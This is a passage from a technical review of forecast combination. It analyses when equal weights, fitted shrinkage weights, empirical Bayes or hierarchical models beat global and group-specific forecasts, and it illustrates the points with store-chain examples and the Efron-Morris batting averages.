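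Elliott and Liao included shrinkage of this kind in their simulations. In the case with six near-copies, its MSFE was 1.702, about 2% better than equal weights, but plain estimated weights did much better at 1.614. With seven randomly correlated forecasts and no negative optimal weights, its MSFE was 1.426, against 1.427 for equal weights. Here shrinkage mainly avoided the losses from estimated weights, but it also gave up most of their gains.

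Diebold and Shin (2019), in *Machine learning for regularized survey forecast combination*, use a two-step method that sets some weights to zero and shrinks the rest towards equality. In the European Central Bank's survey, they found that the best solution in hindsight discarded most forecasters and averaged the rest, which resembles the worst case for equal weights that Elliott and Liao later derived. Simpler methods that average a selected subset also beat the mean of all forecasters in that survey.

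Feng and colleagues calculate the amount of shrinkage from the accuracy of the forecasts and the gaps between them, using the same identity that explains the gain from averaging two forecasts. They combined forecasts from 13 predictors of the US equity premium, the return on stocks above the Treasury bill rate, from 1996 to 2019. One month ahead, their method's MSFE was 5.41% lower than the historical mean's in the best of several sample splits, while both equal weights and fully optimized weights did worse than the historical mean. At three and six months no method dominated, and at 12 and 24 months a version of optimized weights that corrects for bias and emphasizes recent data did best. When they extended the data to 2024, their method's one-month advantage persisted but shrank.

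### Constrained, regularized and learned weights

Another way to stabilize weights is to restrict them. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) compare the common restrictions in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. Weights that sum to one keep the combination unbiased if the individual forecasts are unbiased. Also requiring that no weight be negative has the same effect as reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before optimizing, so it is a form of shrinkage. Restrictions prevent the most extreme weights, but the weights they allow can still forecast poorly. In the airline example, banning negative weights would have reduced the weight on smoothing from 1.26 to 1 and the MSFE for the second half of 1953 from 349 to 228, still more than twice the 94 from equal weights.

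Su and colleagues report some of the clearest recent gains over the simple mean. Their method gives less weight to forecasts far from the current average and pulls all the weights towards values based on past accuracy. They tested it on forecasts of Walmart's sales from the M5 competition, using 154 series and pools of 5 to 50 leading teams. Its scaled root mean squared error was 2.3% to 6.2% below that of the simple mean, or roughly 4% to 12% lower in squared error. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, from 2000 to mid-2025, it reduced the root error by 4.1% for GDP growth, 5.7% for changes in unemployment and 2.5% for inflation.

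The same tests included a less restrained method, ridge regression, which shrinks weights towards zero instead of towards equality and does not make them sum to one. On the Walmart data, where it had to estimate as many as 50 weights from only 21 days of past forecasts, its root errors were 24% to 554% above those of the simple mean. In the survey it did 43% to 72% worse on average, although it was the best method for forecasting unemployment one quarter ahead.

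The gains from Su and colleagues' method may not carry over to a pair of forecasts. Two forecasts are always equally far from their own average, so the method's penalty on outlying forecasts only pulls both weights towards one half. Only past accuracy can then justify unequal weights, and estimating weights from it brings back the usual estimation error.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* that the puzzle results from the usual two-step procedure, in which a forecaster fits each model separately and then estimates the weights with the models held fixed. Standard tests of forecast accuracy can then easily miss a real advantage of the optimized combination, which makes equal weights look better than they are. Estimating the models and the weights together, where possible, avoids the problem. Someone who only receives forecasts from a survey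 can't do this, because they don't build the models.

Montero-Manso and Scharth (2026) put the idea to a demanding test in *The Simulacrum*, though they estimate the combination differently. They simulated series as weighted mixtures of an exponential smoothing process and an ARIMA process, both driven by the same random shocks, with weights anywhere from zero to one. They then trained a neural network to forecast these mixtures directly, without fitting the two models or estimating a weight for each new series. Because the network learns from many simulated series, it does not have to derive a combination rule from one short history.

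On real data, they compared it with the equal-weight average of two other networks, one trained only on exponential smoothing and the other only on ARIMA.

| Data set | Series on which the learned combination beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| M4, yearly | 50.7% |
| M4, quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism, yearly | 59.1% |
| Tourism, quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1, yearly | 48.2% |
| M1, quarterly | 54.9% |

These shares of series don't measure how much accuracy the learned combination gained or lost. The real series may also differ from the simulated mixtures, which would limit what the network could have learned about the right weights. But the network's training had removed much of the error that usually comes from estimating a weight from a single series, and equal weights still did better on 41% to 52% of the series in each data set. Montero-Manso and Scharth attribute the narrow margin to the small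 gains available from unequal weights, which agrees with Elliott and Liao's explanation.

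## When does averaging a global and a group-specific forecast capture the gains from heterogeneity?

A global model adds error to the outcome noise because it ignores real differences between groups, and a group-specific model adds error because it has too little data. These added errors are therefore usually unrelated. When they are, the general condition for a useful average depends only on the ratio of the heterogeneity error (H) to the estimation error (V).

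### What makes each cost large

Pesaran and colleagues derive both costs for linear models in which every group has its own coefficients. Suppose a store's sales depend on a baseline, on the price and on chance. Let σ² be the variance of the chance part, T the number of weeks on record, and d the distance of next week's price from its average in the records, in standard deviations. If past sales have no influence on the price, the store model adds

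V = (σ²/T) × (1 + d²)

The error added by estimation is proportional to the noise and does not depend on how much the stores differ. It is smallest when next week's price is at its average, twice as large when the price is one standard deviation away, and five times as large when it is two away.

The global model's cost depends on those differences alone, as long as there are many stores. Let A be the variance of the stores' baselines (their expected sales at the average price) and B the variance of their responses to a price change of one standard deviation. If baselines, responses and prices are unrelated to one another, the global model adds

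H = A + B × d²

An unusual price can therefore increase both kinds of forecast error, and which grows faster depends on how the stores differ. The table below assumes ten weeks of records, a noise variance of 40 and a baseline variance of 4.

| Distance of the price from its average (d) | V | H if responses are similar (B = 1) | H if responses vary widely (B = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
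| 1 | 8 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 8 | 68 |

In an ordinary week, the two models are equally accurate in both chains. In a week with a deep discount, the global model is much better if the stores respond alike, and the store model is much better if they don't. Pick and Timmermann make the same point about panel forecasts generally, and their formula for the optimal weight includes the predictors' values in the week being forecast. A weight that suits most weeks can therefore be a poor choice for a week with a deep discount.

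Extra predictors also raise V. Each additional coefficient adds roughly σ²/T to V in a typical week, if the record is long relative to the number of coefficients. H rises too, but only if the stores differ in the new coefficient.

### Where the quarter comes from

In the earlier example of the chain without prices, both models forecast with plain averages. Let D be the amount by which a store's true average exceeds the chain's, and let L be the amount by which luck raises the store's recorded average above its true one. The global forecast is then too low by D, and the store forecast is too high by L. Over many stores, D² averages H and L² averages V. LD averages zero, because a store with high true sales is no more likely than any other to have had a lucky few weeks. The general formula for equal weights therefore reduces to an added error of (H + V)/4.

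Two stores illustrate the cancellation. Both have a true average of 53 in a chain that averages 50, but one has recorded an average of 55 and the other 51. Averaging each store's figure with the chain's gives forecasts of 52.5 and 50.5, with errors of 0.5 and 2.5. Chance variation in the first store's data offsets part of the global model's error, while in the second it adds to that error. The squared errors, 0.25 and 6.25, have a mean of 3.25, which equals a quarter of the global model's squared error (9) plus a quarter of the store model's (4).

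Averaging halves each model's error, which divides its square by four. The average therefore contains both kinds of error but only a quarter of each squared error, adding (H + V)/4 in total. If H and V are equal, this is half the squared error that either model adds alone.

If the weights are unequal, their squares replace the quarters. A weight of w on the store model gives w²V + (1 − w)²H, which is smallest at w = H/(H + V). Pesaran and colleagues give the general formula for the optimal weight in their third proposition, and it reduces to H/(H + V) when the added errors are uncorrelated.

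| Forecast | MSFE in addition to the outcome noise |
|---|---|
| Global | H |
| Group-specific | V |
| Equal-weight average | (H + V)/4 |
| Optimally weighted | HV/(H + V) |

The last entry equals V times the optimal weight on the group-specific model. Pick and Timmermann write this relation for the full MSFEs, but it holds only for the added errors. With H and V both 4 and a noise variance of 40, applying it to the full MSFEs would give 22, but no forecast can have an MSFE below 40.

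### The one-third-to-three rule

The average beats the global model when (H + V)/4 is less than H, which means that V is less than 3H. It beats the group-specific model when H is less than 3V. It beats both exactly when

1/3 < H/V < 3

This is the general condition for two forecasts, applied to uncorrelated added errors. The range is wide, since the average beats both models even when one adds almost three times as much squared error as the other. Outside the range, the average falls between the two models. It never adds more than half the squared error that the worse model adds.

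On a graph of added error against H, with V fixed, the group-specific model's error is a horizontal line at V, and the global model's is a line that starts at zero and rises one for one with H. The average's error starts at V/4 and rises a quarter as fast as the global model's. It crosses below the global model's line at H = V/3 and above the group-specific model's line at H = 3V. Pick and Timmermann reprint a similar graph from 10,000 simulations, using a combination with estimated weights. When the groups are identical, the global model has by far the lowest MSFE. At low heterogeneity, the combination is worse than the global model but better than separate models, and it beats both once the groups differ enough.

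The formulas above assume many groups, because the global model then has almost no estimation error. With few groups, the chain's average contains a noticeable share of each store's own luck, so the two models' errors are correlated. For simple group means, however, the rule holds for any number of equal-sized groups with independent noise. Let N be the number of stores, and calculate H as the variance of their true averages with N − 1 in the denominator. Every forecast then includes the error in the chain's average, V/N. The models add the following on top of that:

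- Global: (1 − 1/N) × H
- Store: (1 − 1/N) × V
- Equal-weight average: (1 − 1/N) × (H + V)/4

The shared error and the common factor don't affect the ranking, so the limits remain one third and three. Averaging can beat both models even with only two stores. If their true averages are 48 and 52, H is 8, and with five weeks of records V is also 8. The global and store models then both have an MSFE of 48, while the average of their forecasts has an MSFE of 46.

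Independence between groups matters more. Suppose half the variance of the weekly swings comes from weather that affects all stores alike. A rainy month then lowers every store's recorded average, and the chain's average with it, so both forecasts contain the same error and averaging can't remove it. Only the store-specific half counts towards V in the rule. With ten weeks of records, V is then 2 instead of 4, and the ratio is 2 instead of 1. Pesaran and colleagues assume independent groups in deriving their results and do not fully analyze dependence.

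The theory also covers replacing the global forecast with a fixed-effects forecast. The fixed-effects model gives each store its own baseline, so its baseline errors are the same as the store model's, and only differences in the response to price remain. Both added errors are then proportional to the price's distance from its average, so H/V is TB/σ² however unusual the week's price is. In the table of prices, the ratio is 0.25 for the chain with similar responses and 4 for the chain with varied ones. An equal-weight average of the fixed-effects and store forecasts would not beat both of them in either chain.

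### Estimating the ratio from past records

A forecaster can estimate H/V before any new outcomes arrive. The variance of the stores' recorded averages is H + V, so dividing it by V gives 1 + H/V. In the earlier example with eight weeks of records, this is 9/5, or 1.8, so H/V is 0.8.

This quantity is the F statistic, which statisticians use to test whether several groups have the same mean. The average should beat both models when F is between 1.33 and 4, and the global model should beat the store model when F is below 2.

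These limits quantify the warning from Kutta and colleagues about tests for equality. With ten weeks of data from each of 200 stores, the usual test rejects equality at the 5% level once F exceeds about 1.2. At an F of 1.25, it would reject equality even though the global model alone would still forecast better than the average.

An estimate from few groups is unreliable. With 200 groups, F has a standard error of roughly a tenth of its value, but with ten groups it is nearly half. A chain of ten stores could easily observe an F of 1.2 or 3 when the true ratio implies 2. This imprecision matters less because the rule covers a wide range of ratios, so the forecaster only needs to know whether the ratio is extreme.

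### How much of the gain the average captures

Beating both models doesn't mean that the average is as good as it could be. Subtracting the optimum's added error from the average's gives the loss from using equal weights:

(H + V)/4 − HV/(H + V) = (H − V)² / (4(H + V))

The loss is zero when H and V are equal and grows slowly as they begin to differ, because it depends on the square of their difference. If H is twice V, the loss is only V/12.

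We can also compare the average with the most that any fixed weighting could gain from heterogeneity. The optimal weighting improves on the global model by H²/(H + V). The average improves on it by (3H − V)/4. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the possible gain that equal weights capture:

share = 1 − (1 − V/H)² / 4

The same calculation for the group-specific model gives 1 − (V/H)².

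| Costs | Optimal weight on the group-specific model | Share captured by the equal-weight average | Share captured by the group-specific model |
|---|---|---|---|
| V = 3H | 0.25 | 0% | worse than global |
| V = 2H | 0.33 | 75% | worse than global |
| H = V | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| H = 2V | 0.67 | 94% | 75% |
| H = 3V | 0.75 | 89% | 89% |
| H = 10V | 0.91 | 80% | 99% |
| H far above V | close to 1 | close to 75% | close to 100% |

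When H is larger than V, the average always captures at least three quarters of the gain, because it removes three quarters of H and adds only a quarter of V. When V is larger, the share falls from 100% at V = H to zero at V = 3H. But the possible gain is also smaller there, since even the optimal weighting removes only a quarter of H at V = 3H, compared with three quarters at H = 3V.

In the last rows, where records are very long, the average still captures about 75% of the gain over the global model, but the group-specific model alone would capture nearly all of it. A quarter of H remains in the average however many weeks the forecaster collects, so at some point it makes sense to drop the global model. Pesaran and colleagues similarly conclude that combinations in general offer little when heterogeneity is very large or very small, or when records are so long that separate models clearly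 forecast better.

Equal weights also limit the damage from a wrong guess. A forecaster who picks one model without knowing the ratio may choose the worse one and increase the loss by the whole difference between H and V. The loss from averaging is above that of the better model by at most a quarter of the larger of H and V.

### The chain of stores

In the chain, H is 4, the noise variance is 40, and V is 40 divided by the number of weeks on record. The table gives each forecast's MSFE for a short, medium and long record, and leaves out the global model's small estimation error.

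| Weeks per store | V | Global | Store | Equal-weight average | Optimal weights | Optimal weight on the store model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3 | 44 | 53.3 | 44.3 | 43.1 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 4 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 42 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 1 | 44 | 41 | 41.25 | 40.8 | 0.80 |

With three weeks of data, the store models forecast very poorly, with an MSFE 9.3 above the global model's. Their error makes the average worse than the global model too, but only by 0.3.

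After ten weeks, the two models are equally accurate and make unrelated mistakes, so no method that uses these records with one fixed weight can do better than the equal-weight average. The average removes half of the error caused by ignoring the stores' differences. Most of the MSFE comes from weekly swings, so this reduces it by only 4.5%, from 44 to 42.

With 40 weeks of records, the average improves on the global model by 2.75 out of a possible 3.2, or 86%, but using the store model alone would gain a further 0.25. The average beats both models for records of 4 to 29 weeks and ties with the store model at 30.

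The same calculation works for any chain. H and V are equal when the number of observations per group equals the noise variance divided by the variance of the true averages, here 40/4 = 10. The averaged forecast beats both models when the number of observations per group is between one third of that value and three times it. If the true averages had a variance of 40, H and V would be equal after one week, and separate models would win after the third. With a variance of 0.4, H and V would be equal after 100 weeks, and the averaged forecast would be the best of the three from week 34 to week 299. Whether a record is long enough to favor separate models therefore depends on how much the groups differ relative to the noise.

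These figures are averages over the chain, and the best forecast varies from store to store. With ten weeks of records, the global model still has the lowest expected error for stores whose true average is within about 1.2 units of 50, because 50 is nearly right for them. The store model is best for stores more than about 3.5 units away. If the true averages follow a normal distribution, about 44% of stores are in the first group and about 8% in the second. The equal-weight average is best for the remaining 48%. It has the lowest average error across the chain because it reduces both the store model's noise in ordinary stores and the global model's large errors in unusual ones.

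### When differences between groups are related to the predictors

So far, the stores' coefficients have been unrelated to their prices. In practice, a manager whose customers respond strongly to discounts may offer more of them. Pesaran and colleagues call this link between coefficients and prices correlated heterogeneity. It affects H, and in some models it also makes the two forecasts' errors correlated.

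Stores with large price changes provide most of the information about the effect of price, so a global regression's estimate moves towards their response and away from that of the average store. This is a problem for estimating the average response, but it helps forecasting because the global model is then most accurate in the stores where price matters most. In their second proposition, Pesaran and colleagues therefore subtract a term from H for the part of the differences that the global coefficients absorb. What remains can't be negative, because it is the leftover variance from a regression of the groups' deviations on the predictors. The benefit depends on the relationship staying the same. If head office imposed one discount policy on all stores, the global model would have been fitted to the wrong mix of prices.

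Models that use past outcomes as predictors nearly always have correlated heterogeneity. Suppose each store's sales, measured from their normal level, equal a store-specific fraction of last week's deviation plus noise with a variance of 1. Stores where deviations persist have larger swings, so they dominate the global regression. Pesaran and colleagues consider cases where the fractions are spread evenly over a range of width 1. When the mean fraction is 0.3, H is about 0.12. When it is 0.49, so that some stores have fractions close to 1, H rises to about 0.21, although the fractions are just as spread out. Based on their formulas, the global regression in the second case would give an estimate of about 0.74 instead of 0.49. A global model that used the true mean of 0.49 would do much worse, with an H of about 0.38.

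Past outcomes also make the two models' added errors correlated. A regression on a short record tends to underestimate persistence, so in a highly persistent store, the store model is likely to forecast too quick a return to normal. The global model is likely to do the same, because its fraction is too low for that store. Let P now be the average product of the two added errors. By the general formula, the correlation adds P/2 to the average's MSFE. In the notation of Pesaran and colleagues, P is ψ/T, so it shrinks as the record lengthens.

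A rough calculation suggests that P is usually small. In the model with one past outcome and no baseline to estimate, the regression underestimates the fraction by 2/T of its true value, by a standard approximation, so P is about 2H/T. With 20 weeks of records, P is a tenth of H, and the range in which the average beats both models narrows from 0.33–3 to about 0.36–2.5. At H = V, the average adds 55% of what either model adds, instead of 50%. The approximation is poor for stores close to full persistence, where the correlation could matter more.

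Pesaran and colleagues estimate the bias behind P by splitting each group's record in half and refitting the group's model to each half. Halving a record roughly doubles the bias, so the mean of the two half-record estimates minus the full-record estimate is approximately the full-record bias. The method needs fairly long records, where P matters least.

P is zero if past outcomes don't influence the predictors, even when the stores' responses are related to those predictors. Past outcomes don't influence the weather or public holidays, but they do influence prices if a manager cuts them after a bad week. Without such influence, the one-third-to-three rule still applies once H allows for what the global model has absorbed.

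### When the labels mark no real difference

Head office could also sort its data by something irrelevant, such as the first letter of the manager's surname. With enough data per letter, a separate model for each would forecast about as well as the global model, but no better. H is then zero, so there is no gain to capture. The global model adds almost nothing to the error, the group-specific model adds V, and the average adds V/4.

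Suppose the 200 stores were identical, each with ten weeks of records. The global model would have an MSFE of about 40, the store models 44 and the average 41. Equal weights would therefore raise the MSFE by 2.5% relative to the global model, a quarter of the increase from fitting separate models. This is somewhat reassuring for a forecaster who can't rule out that the stores differ.

A forecaster who tries to calculate the optimal weight may not notice that the labels are useless. Even if the stores were identical, their recorded averages would have a variance of 4 from luck alone. Using this variance as H gives the store model a weight of 4/(4 + 4), or one half, when the right weight is zero. Without a correction, the calculated weight on the store model tends to be at least one half, however similar the stores are. Pick and Timmermann give a corrected version that first subtracts the estimation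 error from the observed spread. Because the corrected estimate of H can be negative, they also report a restriction that keeps the weight between zero and one.

Many real labels fall between these extremes, and a coarser grouping can change which forecast wins. Suppose the chain has ten regions of 20 stores each, and regional differences account for 1 of the 4 units of variance between stores. A regional model averages the records of 20 stores, so with ten weeks of data, estimation error adds only 0.2 to its MSFE. The ratio of H to V is then 5, and the regional model has an MSFE of 43.2, slightly better than the 43.3 from averaging it equally with the global model. But both forecasts ignore the differences between stores within a region. Averaging the global forecast with each store's own forecast lowers the MSFE to 42, even though a store's own record is far noisier than its region's.

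## When do fitted weights or a hierarchical model do better than equal weights?

The equal-weight average moves each store's forecast halfway towards the chain's. Statisticians call such a move *partial pooling*, or *shrinkage*, and the shrinkage factor is the fraction of the distance moved. A factor of zero leaves the store's forecast unchanged, a factor of one replaces it with the chain's, and equal weights set the factor to one half.

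The same holds for linear models with several inputs. If the global and group-specific models use the same inputs, averaging their forecasts gives the same result as averaging their coefficients and forecasting once. For nonlinear models, the two results usually differ.

Instead of using equal weights, a forecaster can estimate the shrinkage factor from the data, fitting one factor for all groups, one for each group, or one for each coefficient. Each successive option adapts more closely to the real differences but requires more estimates. The rest of this section uses the weight on the group's own forecast, which is one minus the shrinkage factor.

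### Why moving towards the mean helps

James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave a formula for the amount of shrinkage. In the version that shrinks towards the groups' mean, N is the number of groups and S is the sum of the squared distances between the groups' recorded averages and that mean. The weight on a group's own average is then

w = 1 − (N − 3)V / S

With at least four groups, normally distributed errors and the same known V for each group, this weighting has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true averages are and even if the groups are unrelated. On average, S/(N − 1) equals H + V, so with many groups the weight is close to the optimal H/(H + V). Equal weights, by contrast, do worse than separate averages once H exceeds 3V.

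*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known illustration. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of at-bats that end in a hit. Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to make the noise more uniform, but the errors below are for the untransformed averages.

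| Forecast | Weight on the player's own average | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Player's own average | 1 | 0.075 |
| Average of all 18 players | 0 | 0.024 |
| Equal-weight average | 0.50 | 0.029 |
| James-Stein | 0.21 | 0.021 |

James-Stein shrinkage cut the error of the players' own averages by more than 70%, and its forecast was closer than the player's own average for 16 of the 18 players. Equal weights achieved most of this reduction but did slightly worse than giving every player the same global forecast. The one-third-to-three rule predicts this, because equal weights beat the global forecast only when F is above 1.33. Here F was only about 1.1, since luck alone would give averages over 45 at-bats a variance of about 0.0043, and the variance across the players was 0.0049.

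The guarantee covers the total error across players, not each player's error. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group, batted 0.400 at first and 0.346 afterwards. James-Stein shrinkage lowered his forecast to 0.294, which was almost as far below his later average as 0.400 was above it. Equal weights gave 0.333. A weight that suits the whole group can shrink the forecast for an exceptional member too far. For this reason, Efron and Morris had proposed limiting how far any one estimate may move.

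### One fitted weight for all groups

Pesaran and colleagues focus mainly on a single weight that all groups share. In the notation used here, it is

w = (H − P) / (H + V − 2P)

where P is again the average product of the two models' added errors, so the weight is H/(H + V) when those errors are unrelated. It can change from week to week with the predictors, but in any one week it is the same for every store.

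Sharing the weight makes it much cheaper to estimate. A single store that learns its weight from past forecast errors has to contend with all the noise in its weekly sales. The head office of a chain can instead compare the spread of 200 store averages with the week-to-week variation within stores. If V is known, the errors are normal and all records are equally long, the James-Stein weight adds

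2V² / (N(H + V))

to the MSFE of the best fixed weight. For the chain with ten weeks of records, this is only 0.02 on an MSFE of 42.

Equal weights have no such loss, but they lose accuracy when H and V differ. Setting the two losses equal gives the range in which equal weights are at least as good as the fitted weight.

| Number of groups | Equal weights do better when H/V is between |
|---|---|
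| 5 | 0 and 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.06 and 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.35 and 1.6 |
| 50 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| 200 | 0.8 and 1.2 |

With a handful of groups, the forecaster has little reason to fit a weight unless the groups clearly differ a lot. With 200 groups, the fitted weight is better in almost every case, and where it is worse the difference is tiny. The gains are also modest. In the chain, fitting the weight would lower the MSFE by 2.6% with three weeks of records and by 1.1% with forty weeks.

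### A weight for each group

A shared weight ignores the fact that some groups have much longer records than others. The remedy is to calculate the weight with each group's own estimation cost:

wᵢ = Hᵢ / (Hᵢ + Vᵢ)

For store averages, Hᵢ is the same for every store and Vᵢ is the noise variance divided by the store's number of weeks. With predictors, both also depend on the predictors' values next week. In the earlier example with a price two standard deviations from its average, the weight on the store model would be 0.29 if stores respond alike and 0.77 if their responses vary widely. Pesaran and colleagues note that these weights are optimal only if the predictors do not depend on past outcomes and are unrelated to the groups' coefficients.

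An old store in the chain has 160 weeks of records, and a new one has two. H is 4 for both, but V is 0.25 for the old store and 20 for the new one. The table shows the MSFE that each method adds to the outcome noise, ignoring the small error in the chain's average.

| Method | Old store | New store | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Store's own | 0.25 | 20.00 | 10.13 |
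| Equal weights | 1.06 | 6.00 | 3.53 |
| One fitted weight (0.28) | 2.08 | 3.66 | 2.87 |
| A weight for each store (0.94 and 0.17) | 0.24 | 3.33 | 1.78 |

In the last column, equal weights beat both models. But they do worse than the store's own forecast in the old store and worse than the global forecast in the new one. A chain can therefore satisfy the one-third-to-three rule on average even if no single store does. The shared fitted weight lowers the mean error by almost a fifth, but it raises the old store's error because the noise in the new store mostly determines the weight.

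A forecaster can get much of the benefit of separate weights without fitting any. Using the old store's own forecast for the old store and the global forecast for the new store would add 0.25 and 4 respectively, a mean of 2.13.

A store that opens tomorrow has no sales history from which to make its own forecast, a problem economists call a cold start. If only the chain's sales are available, the store's own data get zero weight and the forecast is the global one. Pick and Timmermann suggest finding clusters of existing series that resemble the new one, taking a weighted average of their forecasts, and using the differences within each cluster to gauge the result's uncertainty. A similar problem arises when a group has fewer observations than its model has coefficients, because ordinary regression then has no unique solution.

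Separate weights can also do poorly if each group's noise variance has to be estimated from its own short record. With ten weeks of data, that estimate has a standard error of 47%. In the chain, where the right weight is 0.5, an error of this size would move the estimated weight to about 0.40 or 0.65. This adds about 0.1 to the MSFE, five times as much as estimating one shared weight does. If stores are about equally noisy, head office can avoid most of this loss by estimating a single noise variance for all of them, so that the weights differ only with the length of each store's record.

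### A weight for each coefficient

Groups often differ in only some respects. Suppose the stores' baselines have a variance of 16 but all stores respond to price in the same way. With ten weeks of records, a noise variance of 40 and a price one standard deviation from its average, the store model adds an error of 8, half from the baseline and half from the response to price. The global model adds 16, all from the baseline.

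The ratio of H to V is 2, so the equal-weight average should beat both models, and it does, adding 6. But the average moves the baseline too far towards the chain's and the response not far enough. Even the best single weight has this problem.

| Method | Error from baseline | Error from response to price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Best single weight (0.67) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
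| Fixed effects | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| A weight for each coefficient (0.8 and 0) | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

*Empirical Bayes* methods choose such weights from the data. They treat the groups' coefficients as draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from all the groups, and use it to adjust each group's estimates. Pesaran and colleagues use a version from Hsiao, Pesaran and Tahmiscioglu (1999). Let Ω be the matrix of variances and covariances of the true coefficients across groups, and Sᵢ the corresponding matrix for the estimation errors in group i. The adjusted coefficients are

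Wᵢ × (group's estimates) + (I − Wᵢ) × (mean of all groups' estimates)

with Wᵢ = Ω(Ω + Sᵢ)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With one coefficient, this reduces to H/(H + V). With several, a coefficient that varies little across groups moves most of the way to the mean, and one that varies a lot stays close to the group's own estimate. If the estimation errors of two coefficients are correlated, evidence about one also changes the estimate of the other.

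Unlike the other fitted weights, Wᵢ does not depend on the predictors in the period being forecast, so the forecaster can adjust the coefficients once and use them whatever next week's price turns out to be. But the method has to estimate more quantities. Ω contains 3 separate variances and covariances for two coefficients, 15 for five and 55 for ten, so a chain with 20 stores could not estimate Ω well for a model with many coefficients.

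A random-effects model is a simpler compromise that gives all groups the same response and shrinks only their baselines, with a weight of H/(H + V) on each group's own baseline. In the example above, it would therefore also add 3.2. It suits stores that sell different amounts but respond similarly to price, and it performs poorly when their responses differ.

### When estimation error passes for heterogeneity

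All these weights require an estimate of H. The earlier example of identical stores showed the danger of using the raw spread of the groups' estimates, which averages H + V. In general, using it in place of H gives

w = (H + V) / (H + 2V)

If H and V are equal, this puts a weight of 2/3 on the group's own forecast when the right weight is 1/2. The next table shows the added errors at other ratios of H to V, as multiples of V. It assumes there are enough groups to measure the spread accurately.

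| H/V | Right weight | Weight from the raw spread | Added error, right weight | Added error, raw spread | Added error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.75 |

The uncorrected weight does as well as equal weights when the groups are identical, worse until H reaches about 1.56 times V, and better above that. Once H is 3 times V, leaving out the correction hardly matters. Having more groups does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

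The published formulas of Pesaran and colleagues contain this error. For the shared weight, their equation 40 estimates H as the average squared gap between the global and group-specific forecasts. That gap includes the group model's estimation error, so if the errors are unrelated, its square averages H + V. For empirical Bayes, equation 44 uses the raw spread of the groups' coefficients as Ω, again without subtracting the estimation variance. They do subtract it in their random-effects forecast when they calculate how much the baselines differ.

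Their appendix includes the extra term in the derivation and then drops it because it shrinks as records lengthen, which is reasonable for long records. But the extra term is V, which does not depend on the number of groups. So the appendix can't be right that, if past outcomes do not influence the predictors, the estimate of H is accurate in short records as long as there are enough groups. Pick and Timmermann, who wrote the same article with a third author, avoid the error in their review by using the corrected weight.

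The corrected estimate of H is noisy when there are few groups. With ten groups and equal H and V, about one data set in eight would show less spread than estimation error alone would be expected to produce. The corrected H is then negative, the restricted weight is zero, and every group gets the global forecast even though the groups really differ. Equal weights avoid this risk, which is one reason they perform well in the table when there are few groups.

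### Hierarchical models and their priors

A full hierarchical model averages the forecasts over all values of H instead of choosing one. It starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which values the forecaster considers plausible before seeing the data, and weights each value by how well it fits both the prior and the data. A data set with little visible spread therefore leads to strong shrinkage, but not necessarily to complete pooling.

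Pesaran and colleagues test a hierarchical model in their supplement, using the framework of Lindley and Smith (1972). Each group's coefficients come from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and covariance matrix. The mean, the covariance matrix and the noise variance all have priors. In each of 1,500 rounds, they draw each set of unknowns in turn, given the current values of the others. They discard the first 500 rounds and average the forecasts from the rest.

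They tried three priors, all meant to be weakly informative, and accuracy in the simulations depended largely on which one they chose. In their applications to house prices and inflation, the prior for the noise variance made little difference, but the priors for the coefficients could change accuracy substantially.

The size of the numbers explains much of this. The priors for the spread of the coefficients had scales of 1, 10 and 100, and each counted as much as three additional groups. In the simulations with the most heterogeneity, the true variance of one coefficient, the effect of last period's outcome, was only about 0.083. Even if the computer knew this coefficient exactly for all 100 groups, its estimate of the variance would be roughly

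(100 × 0.083 + 3 × prior scale) / 103

This is about 0.11 with a scale of 1, 0.37 with a scale of 10 and 3.0 with a scale of 100. The last estimate is 36 times too large, so the model would estimate this coefficient almost separately for each group, with hardly any shrinkage. A prior that looks vague can still overwhelm the evidence from 100 groups if its scale is far from that of the coefficient. With 1,000 groups, the three estimates would be about 0.09, 0.11 and 0.38.

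These results are evidence against careless priors more than against hierarchical models. A forecaster who knows that the effect of last period's outcome nearly always lies between zero and one can rule out a variance of 100 in advance. According to Pick and Timmermann, Hsiao and colleagues generally preferred the full hierarchical model to empirical Bayes for short records with past outcomes as predictors. But the hierarchical model took over 1,000 times as long to compute as the group-specific forecasts alone in Pick and Timmermann's timing test with 500 groups and 20 periods, while combining the global and group-specific forecasts with fitted weights took about 3.5 times as long.

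### Averaging over degrees of pooling

The methods so far combine two extremes, complete pooling and separate models. *To pool or not to pool* (Wang, Zhang and Paap, 2019) averages models that pool to different degrees. Pick and Timmermann explain that the weights come from statistics calculated on the fitting data, such as the F statistic or Mallows' criterion. Mallows' criterion is the squared error on the fitting data plus twice the noise variance for each effective parameter.

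Pesaran and colleagues object that weights should depend on expected accuracy out of sample. But the penalty is there to correct for the advantage that flexible models have on the data used to fit them. In the chain of stores, with only the global and store models to combine, minimizing Mallows' criterion gives a weight on the store model of

w = 1 − 1/F

With eight weeks of records, F is 1.8 and the weight is 0.44, which equals the optimal H/(H + V). In this simple case, the criterion automatically subtracts V from the spread. Pesaran and colleagues also object that the theory does not cover models that use past outcomes as predictors or have coefficients related to the predictors, and this objection is harder to answer.

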